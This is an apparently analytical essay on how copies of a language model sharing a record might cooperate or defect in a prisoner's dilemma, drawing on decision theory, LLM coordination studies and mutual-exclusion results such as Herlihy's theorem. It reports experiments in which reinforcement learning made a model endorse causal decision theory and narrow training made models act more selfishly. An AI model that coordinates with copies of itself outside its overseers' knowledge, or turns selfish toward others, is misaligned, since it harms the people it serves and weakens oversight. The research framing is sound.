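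The same study tested both ways of breaking a tie, on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the simultaneous version. One prompt told the philosophers to vary their timing at random, sometimes waiting a turn or two before taking a fork. Another told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Neither prompt led to a deadlock in 20 episodes, while the standard prompt led to one in 90% of episodes. With so few episodes, the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%. The whole table ate 0.73 meals per step with numbering and 0.28 with random timing.

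Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% with five philosophers to 10% with ten, whereas the race formula gives a higher probability for larger groups. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that a complete standstill is only one of many possible arrangements of a larger table. A race can occur between two instances even if the others aren't stuck, so adding instances still makes it more likely that some pair will act without seeing each other's choices.

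*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a June study by the same researchers, shows why a deadlock rate doesn't measure how often races occur. Copies of one model again played all the philosophers, but they took turns in a shuffled order and each saw the current state of its two forks, so no philosopher moved without seeing what its neighbours had just done. Deadlock rates at a table of five still ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 to 90% for a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, over 30 episodes each. GPT-5.4 deadlocked in 53% of episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17%, but its philosophers never ate.

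Claude's 10% here and the earlier version's 60% in DPBench's sequential test come from studies too different to compare, so they don't show that newer models coordinate better. The June episodes lasted five rounds, the researchers did not count running out of time as deadlock, and there was no random player for comparison.

None of these experiments measures a race in a prisoner's dilemma between copies. A deadlock hurts all the philosophers, and the agents in the other studies had tasks to finish and nothing to gain at each other's expense. In the forced simultaneous games, the experimenters set p to 1. An operator could estimate p for a pair of instances by recording when each last read the shared record and when each write became visible, then counting how often both reads came before either write. Start times and the model's usual reasoning time would be enough for a first estimate.

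## What should an instance do when it finds the record empty?

An instance that finds the record empty may be the first to move, in which case the other instance will read its entry before choosing. Or the two may be in a race, and neither will learn the other's move in time. The instance can't tell these situations apart by looking at the record, yet cooperating can earn a reply only if the other instance will read the entry. (Someone may also have erased an earlier entry, but assume for now that nobody has.)

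So the instance needs to estimate the *blind-pair probability*, q, the chance that the other instance also acts blind, given that this one has found the record empty.

### How an empty record changes the odds

An empty record is evidence of a race, so an instance should not use the race probability, p, as its estimate of q, because p is the chance of a race before either instance has read anything.

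When p is 0.31, the value for 10-second windows that start within the same minute, 31 of every 100 pairs of instances race. Both instances in each of these pairs find the record empty, making 62 empty reads. In each of the other 69 pairs, one instance finds the record empty and the other finds an entry, adding 69 more. Of the 131 empty reads, 62 occur in a race, so q is 0.47.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. An instance in a race always finds the record empty. Without a race it finds the record empty half the time, because it is equally likely to read first or second. Its overall chance of finding the record empty is p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2, and races account for p of that:

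q = 2p/(1 + p)

With start times spread over 60 seconds, as before, the values are:

| Time from read to visible write | Race probability (p) | Blind-pair probability (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 seconds | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 seconds | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 30 seconds | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic resembles that of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a researcher tosses a fair coin and wakes a sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. The sleeper remembers no earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. Those who answer 1/3 give tails 2/3, which is also the value of q when p is 1/2. But an instance can use the formula for q without taking a side. The dispute is about whether the sleeper learns anything by waking, since she was certain to wake. An instance that finds the record empty has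 learned something, because it might have found an entry.

The formula assumes that the instance has no information about who reads first. If it instead believes that, without a race, it would read first with probability s, then q is p/(p + s(1 − p)). Suppose an orchestrator always launches A before B and both know it. A has an s of 1, so its q is p. B has an s of 0, so an empty record proves to B that there is a race, because A's entry would otherwise be there.

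Speed is also a clue. If A needs 10 seconds and B needs 30, p is about 0.53, but if A finds the record empty it should estimate q at about 0.60, and if B does, it should estimate q at about 0.81. B takes longer to produce an entry, so A is more likely to read before B's entry appears than B is to read before A's.

### When a causal reasoner cooperates

A causal reasoner has to weigh a possible reply against a certain cost. If the other instance will read its entry, cooperating is worth 2r − 1 points more than defecting, where r is the reciprocity rate. If both are blind, cooperating is worth 1 point less, whatever the other does. The expected advantage of cooperating is therefore

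(1 − q)(2r − 1) − q

When r is 1, this is 1 − 2q, so the instance should cooperate if q is below 1/2, which means a p below 1/3. A lower r leaves less room for races:

| Reciprocity rate (r) | Cooperate if q is below | Cooperate if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 or less | never | never |

Conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong, so it helps to check the top row without using q. If both instances plan to cooperate on an empty record and copy any entry they find, each earns 1 point whether or not a race occurs. Now suppose A alone switches to defecting on an empty record but still copies any entry it finds.

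- With probability p there is a race. A defects, B cooperates, and A earns 2.
- With probability (1 − p)/2 A moves first. B reads "defect" and defects, and A earns 0.
- With probability (1 − p)/2 A moves second. It reads "cooperate", cooperates, and earns 1.

A expects 2p + (1 − p)/2, or 0.5 + 1.5p. That is less than 1 only if p is below 1/3, which agrees with the table.

These limits are hard for language models to meet. If start times are spread over a minute, p stays below 1/3 only if an instance's write becomes visible less than about 11 seconds after its read. With r at 0.9, the limit is about 9 seconds. If an orchestrator starts both copies at once, p is close to 1 and a causal reasoner should defect, even if it is sure that a copy would reciprocate.

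But this depends heavily on the payoffs. With the dollar payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, cooperating costs \$1,000 in a race and gains \$999,000 if a copy that always reciprocates reads the entry. A causal reasoner should then cooperate unless q is above 0.999. The points game makes races look especially harmful because an instance that cooperates gains no more from a reply than it loses without one.

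### When an evidential reasoner cooperates

In a race, an evidential reasoner also counts its own choice as a sign of what the blind copy will do. Let e be the amount by which its cooperating raises the probability that the copy cooperates, which is the gap c − d from the game without a record. In a race, cooperating is then worth 2e − 1 points more than defecting, so its overall advantage is

(1 − q)(2r − 1) + q(2e − 1)

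Setting e to 0 gives the causal reasoner's formula again. If r is 1 and e is more than 1/2, the result is positive at every q, so a race never changes the choice. If e is 1/3, the instance should cooperate as long as q is below 3/4, which is the case when p is below 0.6.

The remaining combinations are less obvious, because r and e can point in opposite directions:

| | e above 1/2 | e below 1/2 |
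|---|---|---|
| **r above 1/2** | always cooperate | cooperate if q is low enough |
| **r below 1/2** | cooperate if q is high enough | always defect |

The bottom-left cell matters more than it may seem to. Once an evidential reasoner has read "cooperate", it defects, so its r is 0 unless training or instructions make it reciprocate. Suppose two such reasoners are certain to match when both are blind, so that e is 1. The advantage of cooperating on an empty record is then 2q − 1, which is positive only if p is above 1/3. These two would cooperate because a race is likely, and a record fast enough to bring p below 1/3 would make them defect.

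If a reasoner picks one policy for both copies before either has read anything, it will choose to cooperate on an empty record, whatever the value of p. If both copies cooperate on an empty record and reciprocate when they find "cooperate", each earns 1 point whether or not they race. If both defect on an empty record, each earns 0. Cooperating on an empty record is better even if neither copy would reciprocate, because each would earn 1 in a race and an average of 0.5 without one (−1 or +2 with equal chances).

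In the points game, a race can change the choice of a causal reasoner that expects reciprocity, or of an evidential reasoner for which only one of r and e is above 1/2. It doesn't change the choice of a causal reasoner that expects no reciprocity, or of a policy-chooser that is confident its copy follows the same policy.

### Can an instance know how well its copy will match it?

The difficulty with the evidential argument is that e is hard to know for models that sample their output. Suppose that both copies have the same fixed probability of cooperating and that A is unsure what it is. If m is the average of A's beliefs about that probability and V is their variance (a measure of how widely they spread), then

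e = V/(m(1 − m))

If A regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, e is 1/3, as before. If A instead uses the U-shaped Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, e is 1/2. If both copies are certain to be blind, an evidential reasoner with this second prior has no preference. Both priors seem to be reasonable ways to represent ignorance, but they lead to different conclusions, and it isn't clear how a model should choose between them.

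If A starts with every value equally likely and then sees how n earlier copies chose in the same situation, e falls to 1/(n + 3), whatever those copies chose. After ten earlier runs, e is 1/13, or about 0.08. With r at 1, A would then cooperate only if p were below about 0.37, which is close to the causal reasoner's limit of 0.33. A shared record that keeps old moves therefore weakens the evidential case for cooperating, because it shows A how earlier copies chose.

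A reader commenting on a Redwood Research blog post makes a similar point about training reward-seeking models. For a given policy, the random draw that selects an action is not correlated with the environment beforehand, so the action matters only through its effects. The reader mentions a possible exception, a twin dilemma in which someone also fixes the randomness. Two instances that used the same random numbers on the same prompt would choose the same action, but operators have little reason to arrange that.

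Different contexts complicate the estimate further. A may have spent ten minutes on a customer's complaint while B worked on an invoice, and each history could affect how that instance treats a point. But two instances in a race have both read an empty record, so their situations are more alike than those of a writer and a reader. A policy-chooser must similarly decide whether a copy with a different context counts as following the same policy, and neither shared weights nor an empty record settles that.

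### Cooperation when nobody knows the order

An instance that finds the record empty is uncertain about its place in the order of play. Gallice and Monzón (2018) show in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* that such uncertainty can make even purely self-interested players cooperate. In their game, players choose one after another whether to pay 1 unit into a common pool, which is multiplied by M and split equally among all n players. M is greater than 1 but less than n, so the group gains if everyone pays, but each player would rather keep the unit. The order is random, nobody learns their position directly, and each player sees only what the last m players did.

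In the equilibrium with full cooperation, everyone pays unless they see that someone has defected. A player who sees only payments knows that paying will lead all later players to pay, and that defecting will lead them all to defect. With ten players and an M of 2.5, paying earns 1.5 units. Defecting in position t earns 0.25 for each earlier payment, or 0.25(t − 1). A player who knew that she was tenth would defect and earn 2.25. Knowing this, earlier players would have less reason to pay, and cooperation would break down, starting with the last player. But if a player sees one payment and knows only that she isn't first, her expected position is sixth. Defecting would then earn her 1.25 on average, less than the 1.5 from paying, so she pays.

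Gallice and Monzón prove that full cooperation is possible if M is at least 2(1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)), and that below this value nobody contributes in any equilibrium. But two players can't meet this condition. With n at 2 and m at 1, M would have to be at least 2, and the game is a dilemma only if M is less than 2. Players near the front can tell their position from the size of their sample, so in a game of two, a player who sees one earlier move knows she is last. She defects because there is nobody left to influence.

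Likewise, an instance that finds an entry in a shared record knows that it is last, and if it reasons causally it has no reason to reciprocate. A race makes an instance that finds the record empty less certain of its position, but for cooperation, the instance that finds an entry would have to be the uncertain one.

Adding instances doesn't make Gallice and Monzón's equilibrium possible in the points game either. In their version where every player plays a prisoner's dilemma against every other, each player gets 1 for joint cooperation and a lone defector gets 1 + g. If there are n players and each sees m earlier moves, with m at least 2, the equilibrium requires g to be no greater than 1 − 2m/(n + m − 1). In the points game g is 1, which exceeds that limit for any n. If g were 0.5 and each player saw two moves, seven players would be enough.

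Clues about position also make cooperation harder. Suppose ten players in the pool game each see the last two moves. Without any other clue, M must be at least 2.22. If each player also gets a signal of its position that is right half the time, the paper's formula raises the minimum to 3.64. Instances often have such signals, since a timestamp or a label like "worker 7" can indicate how many others have already moved.

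### A record that shows only defections

An earlier model does cover two players, because its players have less information. *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma* (Nishihara, 1997) showed that cooperation is possible if chance decides the order of play and the players have incomplete information about that order. Nishihara restates the conditions in a later paper in Japanese, *非協力探知型情報構造によるN人囚人のジレンマの解消* (2008). Each player learns whether anyone has defected before it, but not how many players have moved or whether any have cooperated.

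To get this with two instances, an operator could have them report their moves to a program that issues a warning if one defects and otherwise shows nothing. An instance that sees no warning might be moving first, or the other might already have cooperated. Suppose there is no race and the other instance cooperates unless it sees a warning. Cooperating then earns 1 point. Defecting earns 0 if this instance is first, because the warning makes the other defect, and 2 if it is second. Defecting therefore also averages 1 point, so in the points game the instance is indifferent between the two.

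A race upsets this balance because when both instances choose before any warning can appear, a defector gets the full 2 points. Its expected score becomes 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, which is more than 1 at any p above 0. But the points game only just meets the condition, and other payoffs meet it with a margin. Cooperation survives up to a p of 1/3 if a lone defector gets 1.5 points instead of 2, or under the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld use. Under the dollar payoffs, it survives up to 0.998.

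This design is attractive because no instance has to be willing to reciprocate. Two causal reasoners that would exploit a "cooperate" entry may still cooperate, because neither ever sees one. Nishihara has also argued, in *逐次手番をもつn人囚人のジレンマにおける協力の実現に対する情報構造の有効性*, that when the players are symmetric, no way of informing them produces cooperation more effectively than letting them see defections. Vyrastekova and Funaki (2018), in *Cooperation in a sequential dilemma game*, point out that the theory predicts free-riding both when players know nothing about earlier moves and when they know everything. A complete record can therefore be as unhelpful to causal reasoners as no record.

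In practice, the operator has to hide every other clue to the order, including delays and traces the first instance leaves elsewhere. Another problem is that cooperation is not the only equilibrium. In the 2008 paper, Nishihara proves that if defecting gains a player the same fixed amount however many others cooperate, and each extra cooperator is worth the same, the game has two kinds of equilibrium, one where everyone cooperates and one where everyone defects. The points game fits that description, so each copy still needs a reason to expect the cooperative one.

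### What happens when people play

In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) tested the theory of position uncertainty with 85 people in groups of five. The theory fitted the behaviour of only 27.6% of players, while 48% were free-riders. People in second position cooperated about 44% of the time, whatever they had seen.

Reciprocity gives the first mover a causal reason to cooperate only if the next player's choice depends on the first move. If the next player cooperates 44% of the time either way, cooperating first has no effect on that player, and the first mover loses a point.

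The framing or the payoffs may matter a good deal, though. Anwar and Georgalos studied the public goods version of the game in *Position uncertainty in a sequential public goods game* and found that only a small minority free-rode and that some people behaved altruistically. Other laboratory work on the sequential prisoner's dilemma found that few second movers reciprocate at every set of payoffs, and that second movers reciprocate less often when they gain more by defecting. An operator should therefore be wary of measuring r in one game and using it in another.

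*Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* (Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues, 2020) models players who each have some probability of seeing the other's choice before making their own. Two instances with a shared record are in much the same position. If each is equally likely to read first, each sees the other's move with probability (1 − p)/2, or about 0.35 when p is 0.31. In simulations of repeated games with evolving strategies, visibility increased cooperation in a coordination game but disrupted it in the prisoner's dilemma. Evolving strategies are not language models, but the result counts against assuming that fewer races must mean more cooperation.

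### What current models say and what they do

When asked about decision theory in the abstract, current models mostly reject causal reasoning. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* surveyed seven models in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. All seven said they would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, gave the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty and, as the title indicates, chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Taking one box and smoking fits functional decision theory better than its rivals, since a causal reasoner takes both boxes and a standard evidential reasoner doesn't smoke.

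In a 2026 experiment, researchers asked newer models to name the correct decision theory, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in 100 of 100 samples. If they acted on that answer and treated a copy as running the same procedure, they would cooperate when they found the record empty, whatever the value of p.

The experiment was mainly meant to test whether training could change such views. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 prompts that presented twin prisoner's dilemmas in different terms, such as a story about two vendors setting their prices. Some prompts used the payoffs of the points game, and others offered a lone defector 10 points. Each prompt said that the other player was an instance of the same model with the same prompt.

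The training method was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score well. Kimi produced 16 answers to a prompt at a time. The researchers scored each answer by its average points against the other 15, then reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose that in a very large group 90% of the answers cooperate. A cooperating answer scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, a defecting one scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the group's average is 0.9. Training therefore favours defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The scoring holds the other copies' answers fixed when comparing one answer with another, as a causal reasoner does.

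In 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory after 70 steps of training as it was before. The change went beyond games against copies. On 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential reasoning to agreeing only with causal reasoning, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas with copies. When asked whether it was irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

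This is good evidence that such training can change a model's answers about decision theory, but much weaker evidence of how far ordinary training does so. The researchers designed the set-up to make the effect easy to produce, and they think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model directly on twin dilemmas. They suggest that more general training with several agents might have a similar, perhaps weaker, effect, and that a developer might easily override it by training for the opposite view.

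A model's behaviour can also differ from its stated theory. In a sample from the start of training, Kimi first argued that defecting was the dominant choice, then changed its mind several times and cooperated. It reasoned that identical weights and an identical prompt would produce identical outputs. That isn't true of a model that samples its answers, so Kimi cooperated partly because it overestimated e. A better-informed model with the same theory might have defected.

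A reader commenting on *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* in August 2025 observed that some recent models reason about superrationality, the idea that players who know they think alike should choose as if for everyone. This seemed to help the models at least avoid defecting against identical copies, but the reader warned that other models might exploit them. Training can make behaviour more selfish without any discussion of decision theory. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and then behaved more selfishly in other tests, such as dividing a sum between itself and someone else. Such training could plausibly also lower r, which would weaken the causal case for cooperating when the record is empty.

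None of these tests gave a model an empty record and asked it to move. An operator could run such a test by telling instances the values of p and r and varying both. When r is 1, a causal reasoner should stop cooperating once p passes 1/3, while a policy-chooser and an evidential reasoner that expects its copy to match should both cooperate at every p. Setting r to 0 would distinguish the policy-chooser, which should still cooperate at every p, from an evidential reasoner that is certain of a match, which should cooperate only when p is above 1/3.

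## Can reading and writing alone guarantee that one instance sees the other's move?

So far, an instance that finds the record empty has had to guess whether the other will read its entry. A better arrangement of reads and writes might avoid this. Suppose each instance has its own cell, which only it can write to and the other can read. Both cells start empty, and each instance writes to its own cell and reads the other's in two separate steps.

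### Two orders of steps

The two instances' steps can interleave in six ways. What the instances see depends on whether they look first or write first:

| Order of steps | Only one sees the other's entry | Both see | Neither sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then write | 2 ways | never | 4 ways |
| Write, then look | 2 ways | 4 ways | never |

These are counts, not probabilities, since the instances' timing makes some interleavings likelier than others.

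Looking first is the check-then-act pattern again. In *Cooperating sequential processes*, Edsger Dijkstra considers using it to keep two programs from using a resource at the same time. Each program checks that the other's flag is down and then raises its own. If both check before either raises its flag, both go ahead. In *A Fast Mutual Exclusion Algorithm*, Lamport (1987) concludes that starting with a read is pointless, because every process could find the initial value before any takes its next step.

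Writing first rules out the case where neither sees the other. To see why, suppose that it did happen. A found B's cell empty, so A looked before B wrote. B found A's cell empty, so B looked before A wrote. Each also wrote before it looked. Put together, the order would have to be:

A writes → A looks → B writes → B looks → A writes

If both instances write before they look and neither sees the other's entry, A's write would have to come before itself, which is impossible. By similar reasoning, if both look before they write, they can't both see each other's entries.

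In *The Mutual Exclusion Problem Part II*, Lamport (1980) proves a more general version for processes that raise a flag and then go ahead only if they find every other flag down. His proof holds even if a read and a write overlap in time, and it doesn't need a shared clock. In *The Mutual Exclusion Problem Part I*, he borrows the idea of order from special relativity, where an event precedes the events in its future and can influence only those.

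### Why an entry written first doesn't help

The guarantee is of little use if each instance writes its final move before reading the other's. Both then choose without knowing the other's move in all six interleavings, so the game is always simultaneous. This holds even if A wrote an hour before B started, because B still commits to its move before reading A's cell. If both read first instead, the later instance can at least see the earlier move when the two are far enough apart in time.

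If A instead writes a provisional move, looks at B's cell, and then decides whether to change its own, B sees only an announcement that A is free to abandon, known in game theory as cheap talk. Even if both provisionally write "cooperate" and see each other's entry, each must still choose a final move without knowing the other's. A second round of announcements has the same problem, because either instance can abandon those too.

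The underlying reason, according to Lamport, is that in a single operation a process can tell the others that it has arrived (a write) or check whether they have arrived (a read), but not both. If two processes arrive at nearly the same time, they cannot work out which came first.

### When memory has no single order

The circular argument depends on a write being visible to the other instance by the time the writer reads. But many processors put each write into a queue called a *store buffer* and carry on reading while the write waits to reach main memory.

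*x86-TSO* (Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues, 2010) gives a short example for Intel and AMD processors. Two memory locations, x and y, both hold 0. One processor writes 1 to x and then reads y, while the other writes 1 to y and then reads x. Both can read 0, though this looks impossible, because each write can still be in its own processor's buffer when the other processor reads.

A programmer can prevent this with a *fence*, an instruction that makes the processor empty its buffer before continuing. With a fence between the write and the read, the circular argument holds again. Testing is a poor way to find out whether a program needs a fence, because the effect can be rare. Sewell and colleagues saw it only 4 times in 3.2 billion runs of a variant of this test with one more write on each processor.

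For language model agents, a more likely source of the same fault is a database whose copies lag behind one another. Suppose A writes to one copy at second 0 and B writes to another at second 1. At second 3, each reads from the copy it wrote to, but the copies don't exchange updates until second 5. Both instances read "empty", even though each wrote before reading. To prevent this, each instance has to wait to read until its entry has reached every copy the other might read. An agent can also cause the fault by sending the write and the read as parallel tool calls, since nothing then makes the write finish first.

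### Announcing presence and waiting

An announcement is more useful if it reports only that an instance is present, and a rule decides which instance waits. The rule must prevent the two from waiting on each other. In Dijkstra's next attempt, each program raises its flag and then waits until the other's flag is down. If both raise their flags before either looks, both wait forever.

Dijkstra then lets each program lower its flag and try again. Two people whose phone call drops do much the same when they both redial, get an engaged tone, and try again later. They soon get through because their timing differs. Dijkstra rejects this solution for machines because "our parties might very well be identical", and copies of one model can keep colliding when they retry. He credits the first correct solution to the mathematician Th. J. Dekker, who added a shared variable that determines whose turn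 it is.

Gary Peterson published a simpler algorithm in 1981. *Proof of Correctness of Algorithm 3* gives the code for both sides. Adapted to the dilemma, A's steps are:

1. Raise A's flag.
2. Set the shared cell "turn" to B.
3. Wait for as long as B's flag is up and "turn" is B.
4. Read B's move, if there is one, then choose and write A's own move.
5. Lower A's flag.

B follows the same steps with the names swapped. If both flags are up, only one instance has to wait, because "turn" can hold only one name. Each instance gives the turn to the other, so the one that set "turn" last waits.

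Suppose A raises its flag at second 0 and gives B the turn at second 1, while B raises its flag at second 2 and gives A the turn at second 3. At second 4, A finds B's flag up but "turn" set to A, so A goes ahead while B waits. A writes "cooperate" at second 20 and lowers its flag at second 21, and B then reads "cooperate" before choosing. The two started only 2 seconds apart, so they would have raced if each had just looked at the record and then moved.

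An instance that reaches step 4 and finds no move knows that the other instance will read its move. The blind-pair probability, q, is then 0, and a causal reasoner should cooperate if the reciprocity rate, r, is above 1/2. The order may be arbitrary when the two arrive almost together, but the dilemma is sequential whichever instance goes first.

The algorithm requires someone to tell each instance whether it is A or B. Reads and writes to the shared memory must take effect in a single order, which may require fences. Both instances must also follow the steps, since nothing stops one from ignoring the flags and moving without seeing the other's move.

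The greatest weakness is that B waits forever if A raises its flag and then stops for good. As *Shared-memory Mutual Exclusion* explains, the usual statement of the problem assumes that a process may halt during other work but never while using the shared resource. That assumption is risky for an agent that reasons for 20 seconds in step 4, during which its operator might cancel it or its model provider might have an outage.

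B can't tell by reading the record whether A has stopped or is just slow. Lamport notes that without real-time clocks, there is no way to distinguish a process that has died from one that is pausing for a long time. If B gives up after five minutes and moves, A may resume a second later and move while still believing that B's cell is empty, so that neither instance has seen the other's move before making its own.

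### Herlihy's theorem

It would be better to have a protocol in which neither instance ever waits for the other. Herlihy (1991), in *Wait-Free Synchronization*, proves a theorem that rules this out for reads and writes. The theorem is about *consensus*, a task in which each process starts with a value and all must settle on one of them. A protocol for two processes has to meet these conditions:

- Both settle on the same value.
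- At least one of them started with that value.
- Each settles after a finite number of its own steps, however slow the other is and even if the other stops.

Herlihy calls a protocol that meets the last condition *wait-free*. He shows that no deterministic protocol can achieve wait-free consensus between two processes that use only atomic (indivisible) reads and writes. This result also rules out any such protocol that finishes within a fixed number of steps, since that requirement is stricter.

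The proof assumes that such a protocol exists and derives a contradiction. Let A start with "cooperate" and B with "defect". Either result is possible at first. If A runs alone, it must settle on "cooperate" because it cannot learn B's value, and if B runs alone, it must settle on "defect".

We now run the protocol, choosing which process steps next so that both results stay possible for as long as we can manage. This can't go on forever, because each process must settle after finitely many steps. So we eventually reach a *critical state*, in which both results are still possible but the next step fixes the result, whichever process takes it. Suppose A's next step would fix "cooperate" and B's would fix "defect". Each step is a read or a write, which leaves three cases.

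- **One of the steps is a read.** Suppose A reads and then pauses. A's read changed nothing that B can see, so B, running alone, does exactly what it would have done without it and settles on "defect". But A's read was supposed to have fixed "cooperate". The argument is the same if B is the one that reads.
- **They write to different cells.** The cells end up the same whichever process writes first. Yet the result should be "cooperate" if A writes first and "defect" if B does.
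- **They write to the same cell.** Suppose B writes and A immediately overwrites it. A, running alone, can't tell that B wrote anything, so it settles on "cooperate", although B's write was supposed to have fixed "defect".

Every case leads to a contradiction, so the protocol can't exist. The proof holds for any number of cells of any size, so a larger or more detailed record would not help.

### From agreement to sequential play

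Applying Herlihy's paper to the dilemma requires a further inference, because the paper is not about games. Suppose a deterministic, wait-free protocol of reads and writes always made one instance move first and showed its move to the other before the other acted. Two processes could then use that protocol to reach consensus.

Each process enters the protocol with its starting value as its intended move. A process that has to move without having seen the other's move is first and settles on its own value, while one that has seen the other's move is second and settles on that value. Both therefore settle on the first mover's value, which is one of the starting values, and neither waits for the other. The theorem proves that this is impossible, so no such protocol exists.

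The second process in this argument behaves just like an instance with a reciprocity rate of 1. If a record could guarantee that one of two such instances always saw the other's move in time, they would have solved consensus.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but not frequent success. If two instances with 10-second windows start a minute apart, the later one will normally see the earlier one's move using only reads and writes. The proof allows any pattern of delays, including very unlikely ones, so it doesn't show how likely a race is.

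### Operations that do more than read or write

Computers can provide operations that read a cell and change it in one indivisible step. *Test-and-set*, for example, sets a cell to 1 and returns its previous value. A process can use such an operation to signal the other process and check on it at once, which it cannot do with Lamport's single read or write.

Herlihy ranks operations by their *consensus number*, the largest number of processes for which they can achieve wait-free consensus when combined with ordinary reads and writes:

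| Consensus number | Operations and objects |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reads and writes |
| 2 | Test-and-set, swap, fetch-and-add, queue, stack |
| 2n − 2 | Writing to n cells at once (n at least 2) |
| No limit | Compare-and-swap, fetch-and-cons, memory-to-memory move or swap, queue with a "peek" operation, sticky byte |

Fetch-and-add adds to a number and returns the old value, and fetch-and-cons puts an item at the front of a linked list. A sticky byte is a kind of write-once memory. Compare-and-swap works for any number of processes because only one process can replace the initial value, and all the others then find that process's value there.

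For two instances, test-and-set is enough. Herlihy's two-process protocol adapts easily to the dilemma. Each instance writes in its own cell the move it would make if it were first, then applies test-and-set to a shared cell that starts at 0. The instance that gets back 0 is first, and its provisional entry becomes its move at that point, provided that it does what it wrote. The other gets back 1, drops its own entry, reads the first instance's entry, and then chooses. It never has to wait, because the first instance wrote its entry before applying test-and-set.

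This doesn't extend to three instances. An instance that gets back 1 knows it wasn't first but can't tell which of the other two was. Herlihy proves that no combination of test-and-set, swap and fetch-and-add solves the problem for three processes.

A small addition to an object can also change its ranking sharply. A queue that starts with the items 0 and 1 lets two processes agree on a value, since whichever removes the 0 is first. If processes can also look at the front item without removing it, any number of them can agree. Each adds its value to an initially empty queue, and all of them adopt the value at the front.

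Having the instances send messages instead of sharing a record doesn't necessarily help. Herlihy cites results by Dolev and colleagues which imply that two processes can't reach wait-free consensus through direct messages, even if each sender's messages arrive in the order they were sent. A broadcast that delivers every message to everyone in the same order works for any number of processes. An operator who wants a guarantee therefore needs to know which operations the agents' memory tool provides. If the tool can only read and write files, its consensus number is 1, however sophisticated the agents are.

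### Ways around the theorem

The theorem assumes that no process waits for another, that delays have no limit, and that the protocol is deterministic. Dropping any one of these assumptions makes a solution possible. In Peterson's algorithm, one process may wait for another, so a stopped instance can block the other.

Michael Fischer's algorithm, which Lamport describes, works only if delays have a limit. A process waits until a shared cell holds 0, writes its own number there, pauses, and reads the cell again. It goes ahead only if its number is still there. The pause must be long enough for any process that had also read 0 to finish its write.

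Two instances could use the same idea to choose a first mover. Each reads a shared cell and, if it is empty, writes its name and intended move, waits 30 seconds and reads the cell again. Suppose A finds the cell empty at second 0 and B does so at second 2. A writes "A: cooperate" at second 10, and B overwrites it with "B: cooperate" at second 12. At second 40, A finds B's entry, so it knows that B is the first mover and can reply. At second 42, B finds its own entry and makes the move it announced. Without the names, each would see only "cooperate" and take the entry for its own.

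The method fails if B takes longer than expected. If B's write is delayed until second 50, A finds its own entry at second 40 and moves first. B then overwrites that entry without looking, finds its own entry at second 80, and believes it moved first too. Lamport warns that some computers may have no upper limit even on the time for one memory access, and an agent's reasoning time is far less predictable. It is safer if the model chooses its move beforehand and an ordinary program does the reading and writing. The program could still stall, but it usually writes within milliseconds of reading, so waiting a few seconds before checking the entry leaves a wide margin.

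Randomness removes the need for a wait or a time limit. In *Randomized Two-Process Wait-Free Test-and-Set*, Tromp and Vitanyi build test-and-set for two processes from plain reads and writes plus coin flips. Each process has a cell that can hold "me", "he", "choose" or a reset value. A process that wants to be first writes "me" in its own cell and reads the other's. If the other cell doesn't also hold "me", it wins.

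If both cells hold "me", the processes write "choose" and look again. A process that finds the other has already switched to "me" or "he" takes the opposite value. One that finds "choose" flips a coin to pick "me" or "he". They repeat this only if they end up with the same value, which happens at most half the time. Each process needs at most 11 reads and writes on average, even if an adversary controls the timing. The protocol never selects two winners. Its running time is uncertain, but the probability that it runs forever is zero.

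This doesn't contradict Herlihy's theorem, which concerns deterministic protocols that must always finish. Herlihy points out that his ranking no longer holds if the guarantee may be probabilistic, because plain reads and writes can then do everything the stronger operations can. He develops the idea further in *Randomized Wait-Free Concurrent Objects*.

Language models that sample their output have a source of randomness, but it is a poor substitute for a fair coin because copies share the same preferences. With fair coins, the chance that ten rounds in a row end in a tie is at most about 1 in 1,000. If each copy instead writes "me" with probability 0.9 when asked to pick at random, that chance is about 14%. Having the model carry out the steps itself would also be slow, since 11 steps at 10 seconds each take almost two minutes. An operator can avoid both problems by running the protocol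 in ordinary code with a random number generator and leaving only the choice of moves to the model.

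## Do locks and compare-and-swap put the moves in order?

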